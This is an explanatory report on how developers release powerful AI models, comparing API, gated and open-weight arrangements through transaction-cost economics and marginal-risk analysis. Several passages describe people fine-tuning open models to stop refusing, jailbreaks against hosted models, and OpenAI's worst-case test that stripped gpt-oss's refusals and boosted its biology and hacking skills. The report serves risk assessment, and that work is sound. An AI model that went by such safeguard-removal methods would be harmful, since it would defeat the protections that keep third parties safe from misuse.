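# Open weights, API access and hybrid arrangements: choosing how to release powerful AI models

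## The ways to share an AI model and what control each leaves the developer

A developer that has trained a powerful AI model has to decide who else may use it and on what terms. It can keep the model to itself, sell the use of it over the internet, publish the model's files for anyone to download, or choose something in between. The choice determines who can monitor how people use the model, who can correct its faults and who can switch it off. Much of the argument about this choice is confused because people use the words "open", "open-source" and "access" loosely, so this section begins with what a developer hands over.

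### Weights, and what people do with them

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's output fits the examples. The weights then stay fixed and contain nearly everything the training achieved. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). That is about four and a half bits per weight, and the file fits on an ordinary external disk.

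Running a model, called inference, means computing an output from an input and the weights. This is much harder than storing the file. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed at roughly 20% more than the size of the model, and the price of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory, at about $32,000. On those figures, Kimi K3 needs nearly 1.9 terabytes of memory, which takes at least 14 chips costing about $450,000 in total, not counting servers and electricity. Chip prices have changed since early 2025, but at anything near this price, hardly anyone can run the model at home, even though anyone may download it. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can still rent the chips by the hour.

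Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, but someone else could train the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes more hardware than running it. Solaiman and colleagues report that loading the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in a compact format takes 405 gigabytes of memory, while fine-tuning them all takes 3.25 terabytes. Other methods need less hardware because they adjust only a small set of added numbers, but the results are sometimes worse.

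An API (application programming interface) lets a customer use a model without having a copy of it. The customer's software sends a request to the provider's computers, which run the model and send back only the output. Because every request passes through these computers, the provider can link it to an account, limit how many requests the account makes, and close the account.

A model needs more than published weights to be open-source in the programmers' sense. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight if anyone may download its weights. It reserves "open source" for models whose developers also publish the other essential parts, such as source code, training data and documentation, under terms that let people use, study, change and share the model for any purpose. People still disagree about which parts a developer must include.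 Meta's Llama models do not qualify, because their licence is restrictive and Meta publishes the code for running them but not the code for training them. The press uses the term more loosely. Sina (2026), in *月之暗面Kimi K3正式开源*, announced that Kimi K3 was officially open-source and listed what Moonshot had published: the weights, a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure. The list does not include training data, so Kimi K3 is open-weight by the report's definition, not open-source.

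### Eight arrangements, from closed to open

The usual classification of release options comes from Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which orders releases from 2018 to 2022 in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The more open the level, the better outsiders can audit and study the system, and the less the developer can control its risks. Staged release fits poorly on a scale of openness because it moves a system through the other levels over time. Solaiman treats gating, the selection of who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can add to hosting, an API or a download. A later version by Bengio and colleagues has seven rows. It adds fine-tuning through an API and distinguishes downloads by licence, but has no row for gating. Combining the two versions gives eight arrangements.

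With *internal use*, only the developer's own staff can run the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. The model can still do a lot of work. Moonshot reported that an early version of its Kimi K3 model handled most of the team's optimisation of kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips.

People can use a model through a *hosted application*, which is a website or app the developer controls, or through an *API*, which lets other companies build the model into their own products. Kimi K3 became available in both ways on 16 July 2026. An API can make oversight harder because the user may be another company's customer, and the developer sees the text of a request without necessarily knowing what it is for.

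An *API with fine-tuning* also lets customers adapt the model. The customer supplies training examples, and the provider runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as their example. The provider has to inspect the training examples as well as the requests, because customers can use fine-tuning to override safeguards even though they never receive the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes this point to caution against drawing too sharp a contrast between open and closed models. The paper comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights.

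*Vetted access* means the developer checks users' identity and purpose before letting them in. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic offered its Claude Fable 5 model to everyone but restricted Claude Mythos 5 to the partners in its Glasswing programme (The Tech Outlook, *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Vetted access is in one sense more closed than an ordinary API, because fewer people get in. But it sits further along the scale because those who do get in often receive a stronger model. Mythos 5, for example, is the more capable cybersecurity system on which Anthropic built Fable 5.

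In a *gated download*, approved parties receive the weights under a contract. The standard example is Meta's LLaMA of 2023, whose weights soon leaked. Solaiman considers the gate unreliable as a technical mechanism because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot monitor that, though she accepts that the gate is some barrier. In 2026, Tse and colleagues still listed controlled download among the options for risky models.

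A developer that releases a model with *open weights* gives up control over who can access it. On 27 July 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download, fine-tune and deploy (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

A *fully open release* adds the training data, the code and the documentation. Solaiman's examples are GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI, and BLOOM, from the BigScience community of more than a thousand researchers. Both come from groups founded on the principle of openness, not from large companies. However, Bengio and colleagues' 2026 table places BLOOM one step short of fully open, among the models whose licence restricts what people may do with them.

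The table shows what each arrangement makes possible, but a developer that can monitor or refuse users may fail to do so.

| Arrangement | Can the developer see use? | Refuse a user? | Repair safeguards? | Withdraw the model? | Can outsiders inspect it? | Can outsiders modify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hosted application | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through its answers | No |
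| API | Requests and outputs, but not always the final purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through its answers, but systematically | No |
| API with fine-tuning | Yes, including the training examples | Yes | Yes, though customers' training can weaken them | Yes | As with an API | Within the provider's limits |
| Vetted access | Yes | Yes, before first use | Yes | Yes | Approved users, as far as the terms allow | Approved users, as far as the terms allow |
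| Gated download | Only what holders report | Only at the gate | Only by offering a new version | By contract; copies may survive | Approved parties, down to the weights | Approved parties, and anyone they pass it to |
| Open weights | No | No | Only by offering a new version | No | Anyone, but without the training data | Anyone with the hardware |
| Fully open | No | No | Only by offering a new version | No | Anyone, including data and code | Anyone, including retraining from scratch |

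The developer's control drops most sharply in the table between vetted access and gated download, where the weights leave the developer's computers. A developer has more control over a free chatbot with a hundred million users than over a model that fifty laboratories have downloaded.

Releasing the weights also improves outside scrutiny, because some research on how a model works internally requires them. But a developer does not always have to give up control to get scrutiny. People can learn a surprising amount through an API. EleutherAI, for example, used one to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models, which OpenAI had withheld. A developer can also give auditors full access before release without giving it to anybody else.

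### Why publishing weights is final

A developer that hosts its model can switch it off for everyone, fix it and restore it, as Anthropic did within three weeks in 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. It understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, but gave little weight to the example it had seen, which had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to several security commitments, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s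 return*, 2026). The models came back with a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to block attempts at exploitation (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

Moonshot could do none of this with Kimi K3 after 27 July. It could ask Hugging Face, where people download the model, to remove the files. Bengio and colleagues think such removals hinder many casual wrongdoers, but anyone who has kept a copy can still use it or upload it elsewhere. Moonshot could also publish a repaired version, but nobody would have to install it, including the people whose use had prompted the repair.

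Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public. Z.AI used this flexibility in 2026 with its model GLM-5.3, which it offered first to vetted security partners and then to API customers before releasing the weights to the public.

The asymmetry gives the developer a reason to wait. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of discovering a serious danger in the meantime, multiplied by the harm the developer would then avoid, exceeds the benefit users lose through the delay. Waiting achieves nothing if the developer does no testing during that time or would release the model whatever it found.

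A closed model's weights can become public without the developer choosing to release them. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers. Customers of a hosted model also risk having it withdrawn. Businesses that had built on Fable 5 lost it overnight, through no fault of their own, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights can keep using the same version for as long as they like.

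### The parties

Releasing a model moves powers between several parties. The *developer* trains the model. A *host* stores the weights for download, as Hugging Face does, or runs the model on its own computers for others. With an ordinary API, the developer is usually its own host. An *adapter* fine-tunes or otherwise changes the model. A *deployer* builds it into a product, such as a legal search tool, and the *user* works with that product. *Third parties* have no part in this but may still bear the consequences, as does the victim of a fraud committed with the model's help. The *state* makes the rules and sometimes intervenes directly, as it did in June 2026.

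Under a closed arrangement, one company often fills the first four roles, so a regulator or an injured customer knows whom to approach. Once the weights are public, different parties can fill those roles. An adapter in one country can remove the safeguards, and a host in another can offer the modified model to users the developer will never hear of. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be held responsible for harm in such a case.

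### From GPT-3 to Kimi K3

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. In 2020 it offered the next model, GPT-3, through an API that at first allowed only queries. Solaiman's timelines show that restricted access became more common for language models after GPT-2, especially for large companies' more powerful models.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks only months after o1 appeared. A year later Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Kimi released Kimi K3 in July 2026, publishing the weights eleven days after the API. Kimi said it was the first open model of its size, but conceded that it still trailed the strongest closed models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

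In 2020, a developer that offered a model only through an API could expect its capabilities to stay scarce for some time. In 2026, a competitor may publish a similar model within months. This weakens the case for keeping a model closed, but only to the extent that the competitor's model can do the same things.

The developer therefore has to start by comparing the work and expense of governing each arrangement, rather than relying on a general preference for openness or control. Governing includes finding partners, agreeing terms, monitoring, enforcing and adapting when circumstances change. The developer then measures how much danger a release would add to what existing models make possible, since a large enough addition rules out some arrangements however easy and inexpensive they are to govern. Next it designs each remaining option as well as it can, because comparing a carefully prepared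 open release with a careless API, or the reverse, doesn't show which arrangement is better. Before choosing, it checks what each design would do to competition, who would pay for harm and what the law allows.

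## How transaction-cost economics compares release arrangements

Transaction-cost economics is the study of why people carry out some exchanges on a market, some under long contracts and some inside a single organisation. An exchange's transaction costs are the work and expense of governing it. Every way of organising an exchange has these costs, and economists expect people to choose the way that keeps them low for each kind of exchange. The theory grew out of questions about factories and their suppliers. A developer deciding how to release a model faces a similar choice, with some complications that a maker of car parts does not have.

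### Coase and the cost of using the market

Economics textbooks of the 1930s described an economy coordinated by prices, in which resources move to the uses where they earn more. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that this does not describe the inside of a company, where a workman changes departments because somebody orders him to. Coase asked why anyone needs a boss if prices coordinate production so well.

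Coase argued that firms exist because using the market is costly. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Employment replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to obey the employer's directions within certain limits. A long supply contract can give a buyer similar authority over a supplier. The longer the contract runs, the less the buyer can specify in advance what the supplier should do, so the contract sets only limits and the buyer decides the details later. Coase thought that a buyer and supplier with this relationship may have formed a firm.

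Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) extended the argument to harm. One of its cases concerns a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. If bargaining cost nothing, production would be the same whichever of them the law favoured, because they would strike the deal that made their joint output most valuable. Coase called this assumption very unrealistic. In practice, people rearrange their rights only when the gain exceeds the cost of bargaining, so the initial assignment of rights often stays in place. Publishing a model's weights is an extreme case because it gives everyone the practical power to run the model, and no later bargain can take that power back from all of them.

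### What makes an exchange hard to govern

Coase had not said which exchanges would move inside firms and which would stay outside, and the American economist Oliver Williamson spent much of his career on that question. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson recalled that many economists had distrusted the idea because anyone could invoke some transaction cost to explain anything after the fact. Showing that a cost is large proves little unless the cost differs between the alternatives. The warning applies to AI too, because a developer that already wants to publish its weights can always cite the expense of running an API, and one that wants to keep them can cite the difficulty of enforcing a licence.

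Williamson's predictions rest on two assumptions about people. *Bounded rationality* means that people try to act rationally but cannot foresee or calculate everything, so every complex contract has gaps. *Opportunism* means that some people will exploit those gaps, by deceit if necessary. Williamson argued in his 1985 book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* that it is expensive to tell in advance who will do so.

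Gaps and cheating would do limited damage if both sides could leave without losing much. How much they would lose depends on *asset specificity*, the value an investment loses if its owner must use it with another partner. Specificity is low for a delivery van but high for a mould that stamps the door of one car model. Once a supplier has paid for that mould, the car maker can demand a lower price for the doors. This is the hold-up problem, which a later section explains for a company that depends on one AI provider.

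Companies that build on AI models make less visible specific investments. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how a deployer that runs one developer's model gradually learns its strengths, its typical failures and the best ways to adapt it. Some of this knowledge is useless with a different model, so switching means redoing part of the work. They call the result learning-based lock-in, which is a form of what Williamson calls asset specificity. The degree of specificity varies widely. A shop that uses a model to translate product descriptions might switch provider in an afternoon, but a hospital that has spent two years testing one model on its own records cannot.

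Williamson's 1979 article on the governance of contractual relations added uncertainty and frequency. *Uncertainty* is how often and how badly events depart from what the parties planned for. It matters little when each can find another partner, but a great deal when they are stuck with each other and must renegotiate after every surprise. *Frequency* matters because special safeguards take a lot of work to set up, which is worthwhile only if they are used repeatedly. A developer might reasonably spend a month vetting a laboratory that will use its model every day for years, but not someone with one question.

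### Market, hybrid and hierarchy

Williamson (1991), in *Comparative Economic Organization*, distinguished three ways of organising an exchange. In a *market*, independent parties trade at a price and owe each other nothing further. In a *hierarchy*, one organisation does everything under a common authority. In a *hybrid*, such as franchising, the parties stay independent but bind themselves by a longer-term contract with extra protections.

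Oliver Williamson compared how well each form of organization adapts, and he distinguished two kinds of adaptation. Adaptation is autonomous when each party can respond alone, as when a baker switches to cheaper flour. It is coordinated when several parties must change together, as when an aircraft maker and its engine supplier revise a design.

| | Market | Hybrid | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
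| Incentives to perform | Strong | Middling | Weak |
| Administrative control | Weak | Middling | Strong |
| Autonomous adaptation | Strong | Middling | Weak |
| Coordinated adaptation | Weak | Middling | Strong |

An independent supplier has good reason to cut costs because it keeps the savings, while the head of an internal department usually gains much less from doing so. But managers can settle an internal dispute by giving an order. *Internal organization from a transaction cost perspective* attributes this partly to the law, because courts stay out of disputes inside a firm and leave the final decision to management.

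Williamson drew the comparison as three cost curves. Let *k* stand for asset specificity and suppose, with invented numbers, that governing an exchange costs:

- 10 + 6*k* on a market,
- 20 + 3*k* under a hybrid,
- 38 + *k* in a hierarchy.

The constant is what each form costs when the assets are entirely generic. A hierarchy has the highest constant because it needs managers and procedures whether or not anyone is locked in. The multiplier is how fast costs rise as the parties depend more on each other. It is largest for the market, which has the fewest ways to handle a dispute between parties who cannot leave.

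| *k* | Market | Hybrid | Hierarchy | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 38 | Market |
| 2 | 22 | 26 | 40 | Market |
| 5 | 40 | 35 | 43 | Hybrid |
| 9 | 64 | 47 | 47 | Hybrid and hierarchy tie |
| 12 | 82 | 56 | 50 | Hierarchy |

The market and the hybrid cost the same when 10 + 6*k* = 20 + 3*k*, which gives *k* = 10/3, or about 3.3. The hybrid and the hierarchy cost the same when 20 + 3*k* = 38 + *k*, which gives *k* = 9. The hybrid is therefore cheapest when *k* is between about 3.3 and 9.

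That middle range can disappear if disturbances are frequent. Williamson argued that they hurt hybrids most, because the parties to a hybrid must agree on a response, while a trader on a market can respond alone and a manager can give an order. In the example, the market and the hierarchy both cost 43.6 at *k* = 5.6, where the hybrid costs 36.8. If disturbances added more than 6.8 to the hybrid's cost at every level of *k*, and nothing to the others, the hybrid would never be cheapest. This matters in AI, a field with many disturbances, when a contract requires two organisations to agree on every change.

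A later formal model, in Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?* (2024), gives sunk costs a larger role. It assumes that the parties cannot contract on final production decisions and that renegotiating them is inefficient. If sunk costs are low, competing suppliers own the assets and sell on a spot market. If sunk costs are large, at most one supplier is active, and in that case alone governance depends on how specific the asset is to the relationship.

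### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart thought that this line of work did not explain why people would stop being opportunistic when their firms merged. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), they defined ownership by *residual control rights*, the rights to decide how an asset is used where the contract does not specify it. A merger transfers the power to exploit gaps in the contract from one side to the other but does not remove it. The party with these rights has the stronger position when something unforeseen happens. It can therefore expect a larger share of the gains and invests more in the relationship beforehand, while the other party invests less. For this reason, ownership should go to the side whose investment matters more.

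With an API, the developer holds the residual rights because the model runs on its computers, and it decides when to retire a version or tighten a filter unless it has promised otherwise. The seller therefore fills in the details later, whereas in Coase's long-term contract the buyer did. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the holder makes these decisions for that copy. With a gated download, the developer has whatever rights the contract names, but the holder controls the machine and can act first.

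Weights also differ from the assets that Grossman and Hart had in mind because a developer that publishes its weights can still run its own copy, whereas the seller of a factory must give it up. The developer does lose the power to exclude others, and therefore some of the reward for training the next model. The adopter can invest more confidently, since nobody can withdraw its copy. A developer can try to limit this loss by holding back its best work. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, notes that OpenAI and Google published lightweight models and xAI published an old one, while all three kept their leading models closed.

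### Treating the use of a model as a transaction

No published study seems to apply Williamson's comparison directly to the release of AI models, so its application here is an untested argument. Foster comes closest, with five forms of governance that range from hierarchical supply, through captive platforms, open platforms and controlled openness, to full openness. However, Foster considers the standard classifications in research on global value chains unsuitable for open AI. Those classifications rest on transaction-cost economics, but openness moves the relationship away from transactions and may leave it without the guarantees that come with an ordinary transaction.

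The objection is a good one if a transaction has to be a sale. It is weaker if a transaction occurs whenever someone outside the developer uses the model to do a piece of work. The outsider may pay nothing, but someone still bears the cost of choosing users, setting terms and dealing with problems.

Internal use is a hierarchy in Williamson's terms. An ordinary API contract is a hybrid, even though customers pay by usage as they might in a market. Customer and provider remain independent but have a continuing relationship, in which the provider sets rules, monitors use and can suspend the account. In discussions of AI release, "hybrid" refers instead to arrangements between an ordinary API and open weights, such as gated downloads. We therefore cannot conclude that gated downloads suit moderate asset specificity just because Williamson's hybrids do.

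Open weights can involve more than one of the three forms. The download resembles a market exchange at a price of zero, after which neither side owes the other much. A company that then runs the model on its own machines has brought that work in-house, as in a hierarchy. A company that rents the same model from an outside host is buying on a market. Ellingsen and Miettinen's result suggests that this market could be competitive, because a host that downloads free weights has no training costs to recover. The host still needs chips, though, and Foster warns that the owners of computing infrastructure can keep customers fairly captive even when they offer several developers' models.

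This helps explain why some customers want weights so much. Williamson would expect a company that depends heavily on one supplier to consider merging with it. A hospital is not going to buy an AI developer, but it can own a copy of the model, which gives it control over the version it has tested without having to acquire the rest of the business.

The table compares the costs of governing outsiders' use of a model. Nobody appears to have measured these costs, so the entries are judgements based on how each arrangement works.

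| | Open weights | Ordinary API | Vetted access | Gated download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | None | Low | High for each user | Anything from trivial to high |
| Contracting | One standard licence | One set of standard terms | Higher if partners negotiate | Higher if partners negotiate |
| Monitoring | Impractical | Rises with traffic | Fewer users, closer attention | High, through reports and audits |
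| Enforcing | High, and the offender may be anonymous | Low: close the account | Low: close the account | High, but the offender may be identifiable |
| Adapting | Each holder does its own | Developer changes one system | Developer changes one system | Developer and every holder must act |

The name a developer gives its release arrangement doesn't reliably show how much it spends on screening users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that people often gain access to a gated model on Hugging Face simply by agreeing to share their username and email address, although some models require more. Such a gate costs almost nothing to run and would hardly slow down someone using a false name.

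**Contracting.** Standard documents are cheap because one text serves everybody, but they can still contain significant restrictions. In Foster's survey of licences, Meta's Llama was free for companies with fewer than 700 million users and barred them from training other language models on its output. Such a term might protect the developer's investment or keep out competitors. Williamson met the same ambiguity in the 1960s at the US Department of Justice, which was challenging the bicycle maker Schwinn's restrictions on its franchisees. The department's lawyers thought the restrictions limited competition, while he thought they might preserve the integrity of the franchise system. Choosing between these explanations requires examining the particular case.

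Open licences are hard to monitor and enforce. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 count by Hugging Face of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. There are unpublished derivatives too, and no legal department could track them all. Foster adds that a developer can act against a breach of an open licence only after it has happened, which makes the licence a weak contract. An API provider can act without going to court, but it has to detect the abuse first, and someone has to pay for the monitoring.

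*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes the trade-off for a business choosing between a monitored API and open weights. With an API, the provider supplies updates and controls. Open weights let the business keep its data on its own premises, customise the model and decide when to change version, but it must deploy and maintain the model itself. In Williamson's terms, the API is better at coordinated adaptation, as Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 showed, and open weights are better at autonomous adaptation.

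Gated downloads do worst on this point. If a developer finds a fault after fifty laboratories have received the weights, all fifty have to install the repair, and the developer has to check that they did. This is an example of Williamson's fragile middle range. Where faults are frequent, a model would be easier to govern if either the provider or the holder could act alone.

A low governance cost for the developer can also be misleading. A developer that publishes weights no longer spends money on monitoring, but adopters take on some of that work and some is left undone. Governance is also only part of the total cost. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports Meta's claim that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own infrastructure at about half the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o. That saving could outweigh substantial extra administrative costs, at least for a customer large enough to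 keep its chips busy.

### People who sign no contract

Williamson compares arrangements to find the one that costs the parties least. When a car maker chooses between buying doors and making them, that arrangement may be close to the best one for everyone. This assumption is much less safe for a powerful AI model, because its release can harm people who were not parties to the arrangement, such as someone who loses their savings in an AI-assisted fraud.

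Coase gave the example of factory smoke, which may affect a vast number of people in many occupations, too many for all of them to negotiate with the factory owner. Victims of a misused model are in an even worse position to bargain, because they do not know who they are until the harm has happened, the offender does not want to negotiate, and the developer may be on another continent. Their loss is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the exchange.

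When the parties don't bear the harm to outsiders, they can choose the arrangement with the higher total cost. In the invented cost lines, the market form costs the parties 22 at *k* = 2 and the hybrid costs them 26, so they choose the market. Suppose the market form represents an open download and the hybrid represents an API, with expected harm to outsiders of 15 from the download and 4 from the API. The total cost is then 37 for the download and 30 for the API. The parties still choose the download because it saves them 4, even though it increases the expected harm to outsiders by 11.

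Outsiders can gain as well. If the download also brought them benefits worth 12 that the API did not, say from independent research and cheaper services, its net cost would fall to 25 and it would again be the better choice. The arithmetic doesn't establish which of these cases is realistic, but it does show that a developer's own costs and revenues, even if calculated perfectly, are not enough to determine which arrangement is better.

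Coase also thought it was not enough to ask who caused a harm. In one of his cases, a neighbour built a high wall that stopped smoke from the fires next door from escaping. The nuisance required both the wall and the fires. Coase wanted to know which arrangement would produce the most value overall. For AI, this raises the question of who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, which belongs in a discussion of liability.

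### Clubs, commons and peer production

A sale is an odd model for publishing weights. A seller can choose a buyer and refuse everybody else, but a developer that publishes weights can no longer refuse anyone. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) describes this as relinquishing exclusive control over how people use the model. Copying a file also leaves the original intact, so one user's copy takes nothing from another's.

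Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves as much for others, and excludable if its owner can keep people out. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) scores AI models on both. On non-excludability, where 1 means it is hardest to keep people out, Qwen scores 1.00 and Llama 0.75, while Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT score 0.30 each. That ordering is expected, but Qwen's non-rivalry score of only 0.30 is stranger, because anyone can copy its weights. The index must be measuring something besides the weights, perhaps the hosted service.

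*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes gated release as a *club good*, available to members on certain terms. The comparison is useful, but a swimming club limits membership to prevent crowding, whereas an extra laboratory does not limit other members' use of a model. The risk is that it might misuse the weights or pass them on, and a single leak would end the club's control over access. If each member had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten members (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 39% with fifty (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

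Garrido-Merchán describes open weights as *open access*, not yet a commons. The distinction comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations. These systems lasted because members had rules about who belonged, how much each could take, who kept watch and what happened to cheats. A published model has no such rules. Garrido-Merchán would call it a commons only if a community also governed the data, computing power and documentation behind it. BLOOM, which BigScience trained on a public supercomputer, came closer to this than most models.

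The legal scholar Yochai Benkler challenged the choice between market and firm more directly. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002), he used Coase's own method to explain why thousands of programmers were writing the Linux operating system, most of them guided by neither prices nor managers. He found the same pattern in other projects, including one in which tens of thousands of volunteers mapped the craters of Mars in five-minute sessions, doing work that would normally take full-time specialists.

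Benkler's explanation is that before a firm can assign a task or a market can price it, somebody has to describe the task and the person's abilities, and that description leaves out much of what matters. People often know better than any manager what they are good at and want to do, and if the resources are open, they can just start. Benkler called this commons-based peer production. His argument favors open weights, because no developer can list in advance everyone who might adapt its model to a neglected language or find a flaw in it, and an API provider can allow only the kinds of work it has anticipated.

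Training a leading AI model does not meet all of Benkler's conditions for peer production. Garrido-Merchán summarises three of them: the work must divide into modules, the modules must be small and vary in size, and they must be easy to combine. The P2P Foundation's *Coase's Penguin*, a short guide to Benkler's essay, adds that the necessary equipment must be widely distributed. The equipment needed to train a leading model is far from widely distributed. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 as a company, which is a form of hierarchy, and gave the model away only afterwards.

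Adapting a finished model fits much better, as the derivatives of Qwen suggest. But Linux's maintainers merge good contributions into a shared system, whereas most adapted models leave the original unchanged. And when people can choose their own tasks, a volunteer can translate for a small community, but somebody else can build a tool for fraud.

### Comparing only what is feasible

Every arrangement looks bad compared with an ideal one. Williamson therefore proposed a rule, which he called *remediableness*, that a critic may call an existing arrangement inefficient only after describing a feasible alternative that someone could put into effect with a net gain. Coase had taken much the same position in 1960. He wrote that all solutions have costs and that doing nothing is sometimes best. In his view, when a market or a firm handles a problem badly, a government would not necessarily do better,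 though it might, especially where the harm affects many people.

The rule that arrangements should be compared as they work in practice rules out some popular arguments about AI release. It is pointless to compare open weights as criminals actually use them with an API whose provider catches every abuse. Kapoor and colleagues write only that closed developers can "in theory" restrict or block access. It is equally pointless to compare a real API, with its outages and mistaken refusals, with an imaginary community that polices its own open model. The comparison also has to account for what other developers will do, since a competitor may be about to publish a similar model.

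A weakness of remediableness is that it favours whatever already exists, since critics must produce a workable alternative while defenders of the present arrangement need only wait. The result also depends on whose gains count. If only the developer and its customers count, the fraud victim is again left out of the calculation. Including the victim requires an estimate of how much harm a release would add to what criminals can already do with existing models.

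## Measuring how much an open release would add to misuse

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know the marginal risk, which is the harm that publishing them would add to what people can already do. Criminals already have search engines, ordinary hacking tools and the AI models that other developers have published. Almost any capable model could help them, so a developer learns very little by asking whether a new one could.

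Kapoor and colleagues' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* adapts threat modelling from computer security into a method for assessing how much an open release would add to misuse. An analyst names the threat and who might carry it out, estimates how much of the harm already happens, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was a high-level consensus by January 2025 on judging openness this way.

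The results differ a lot between threats. For software vulnerabilities, Kapoor and colleagues thought in 2024 that open models added little risk, because attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. For sexual images made without the subject's consent, they thought open models added a lot, because people could fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and non-experts could then run it on a laptop. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. None of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though that didn't make them wrong.

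### The threat, the actor and the baseline

If criminals make *N* attempts a year, a fraction *p* of them succeed, and each success costs the victims *H*, then the yearly harm is *N* × *p* × *H*. Marginal risk is the yearly harm with the release minus the yearly harm without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 200 attempts a year without the release, 5% succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The yearly harm is then $5 million. If the release makes attacks cheaper and easier, so that attempts rise to 300 and the success rate to 6%, 18 attacks succeed and the release adds $4 million of harm. But if defenders also use the model to find their own weak points and push the success rate down to 3%, only nine of the 300 attempts succeed, and the release reduces the harm by $500,000.

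Published tests give some idea of *p* under laboratory conditions but almost no information about *N* or *H*. This is a particular problem for biological weapons, where attempts are rare and one success could be catastrophic.

All three numbers depend on who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave this vague, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. Zhang recommends that they specify six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test on undergraduates provides little evidence about what a well-funded team could do.

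A developer also has to choose a baseline, which can be the world as it is or the same model offered through an API. An open release may add almost no misuse beyond what existing open models already allow, but still add a lot compared with an API release. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the API is safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

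OpenAI was the first large developer to publish a full example of the procedure, when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier open-weight releases reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates measure the model as released, but a determined attacker would modify it first.

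The OpenAI team therefore simulated an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They produced a version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that almost never refused, and then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. For comparison they used three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, along with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help towards a known biological threat.

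In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by very little. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. In hacking, the extra training hardly helped. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level, and no model completed any of five simulated networks without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them.

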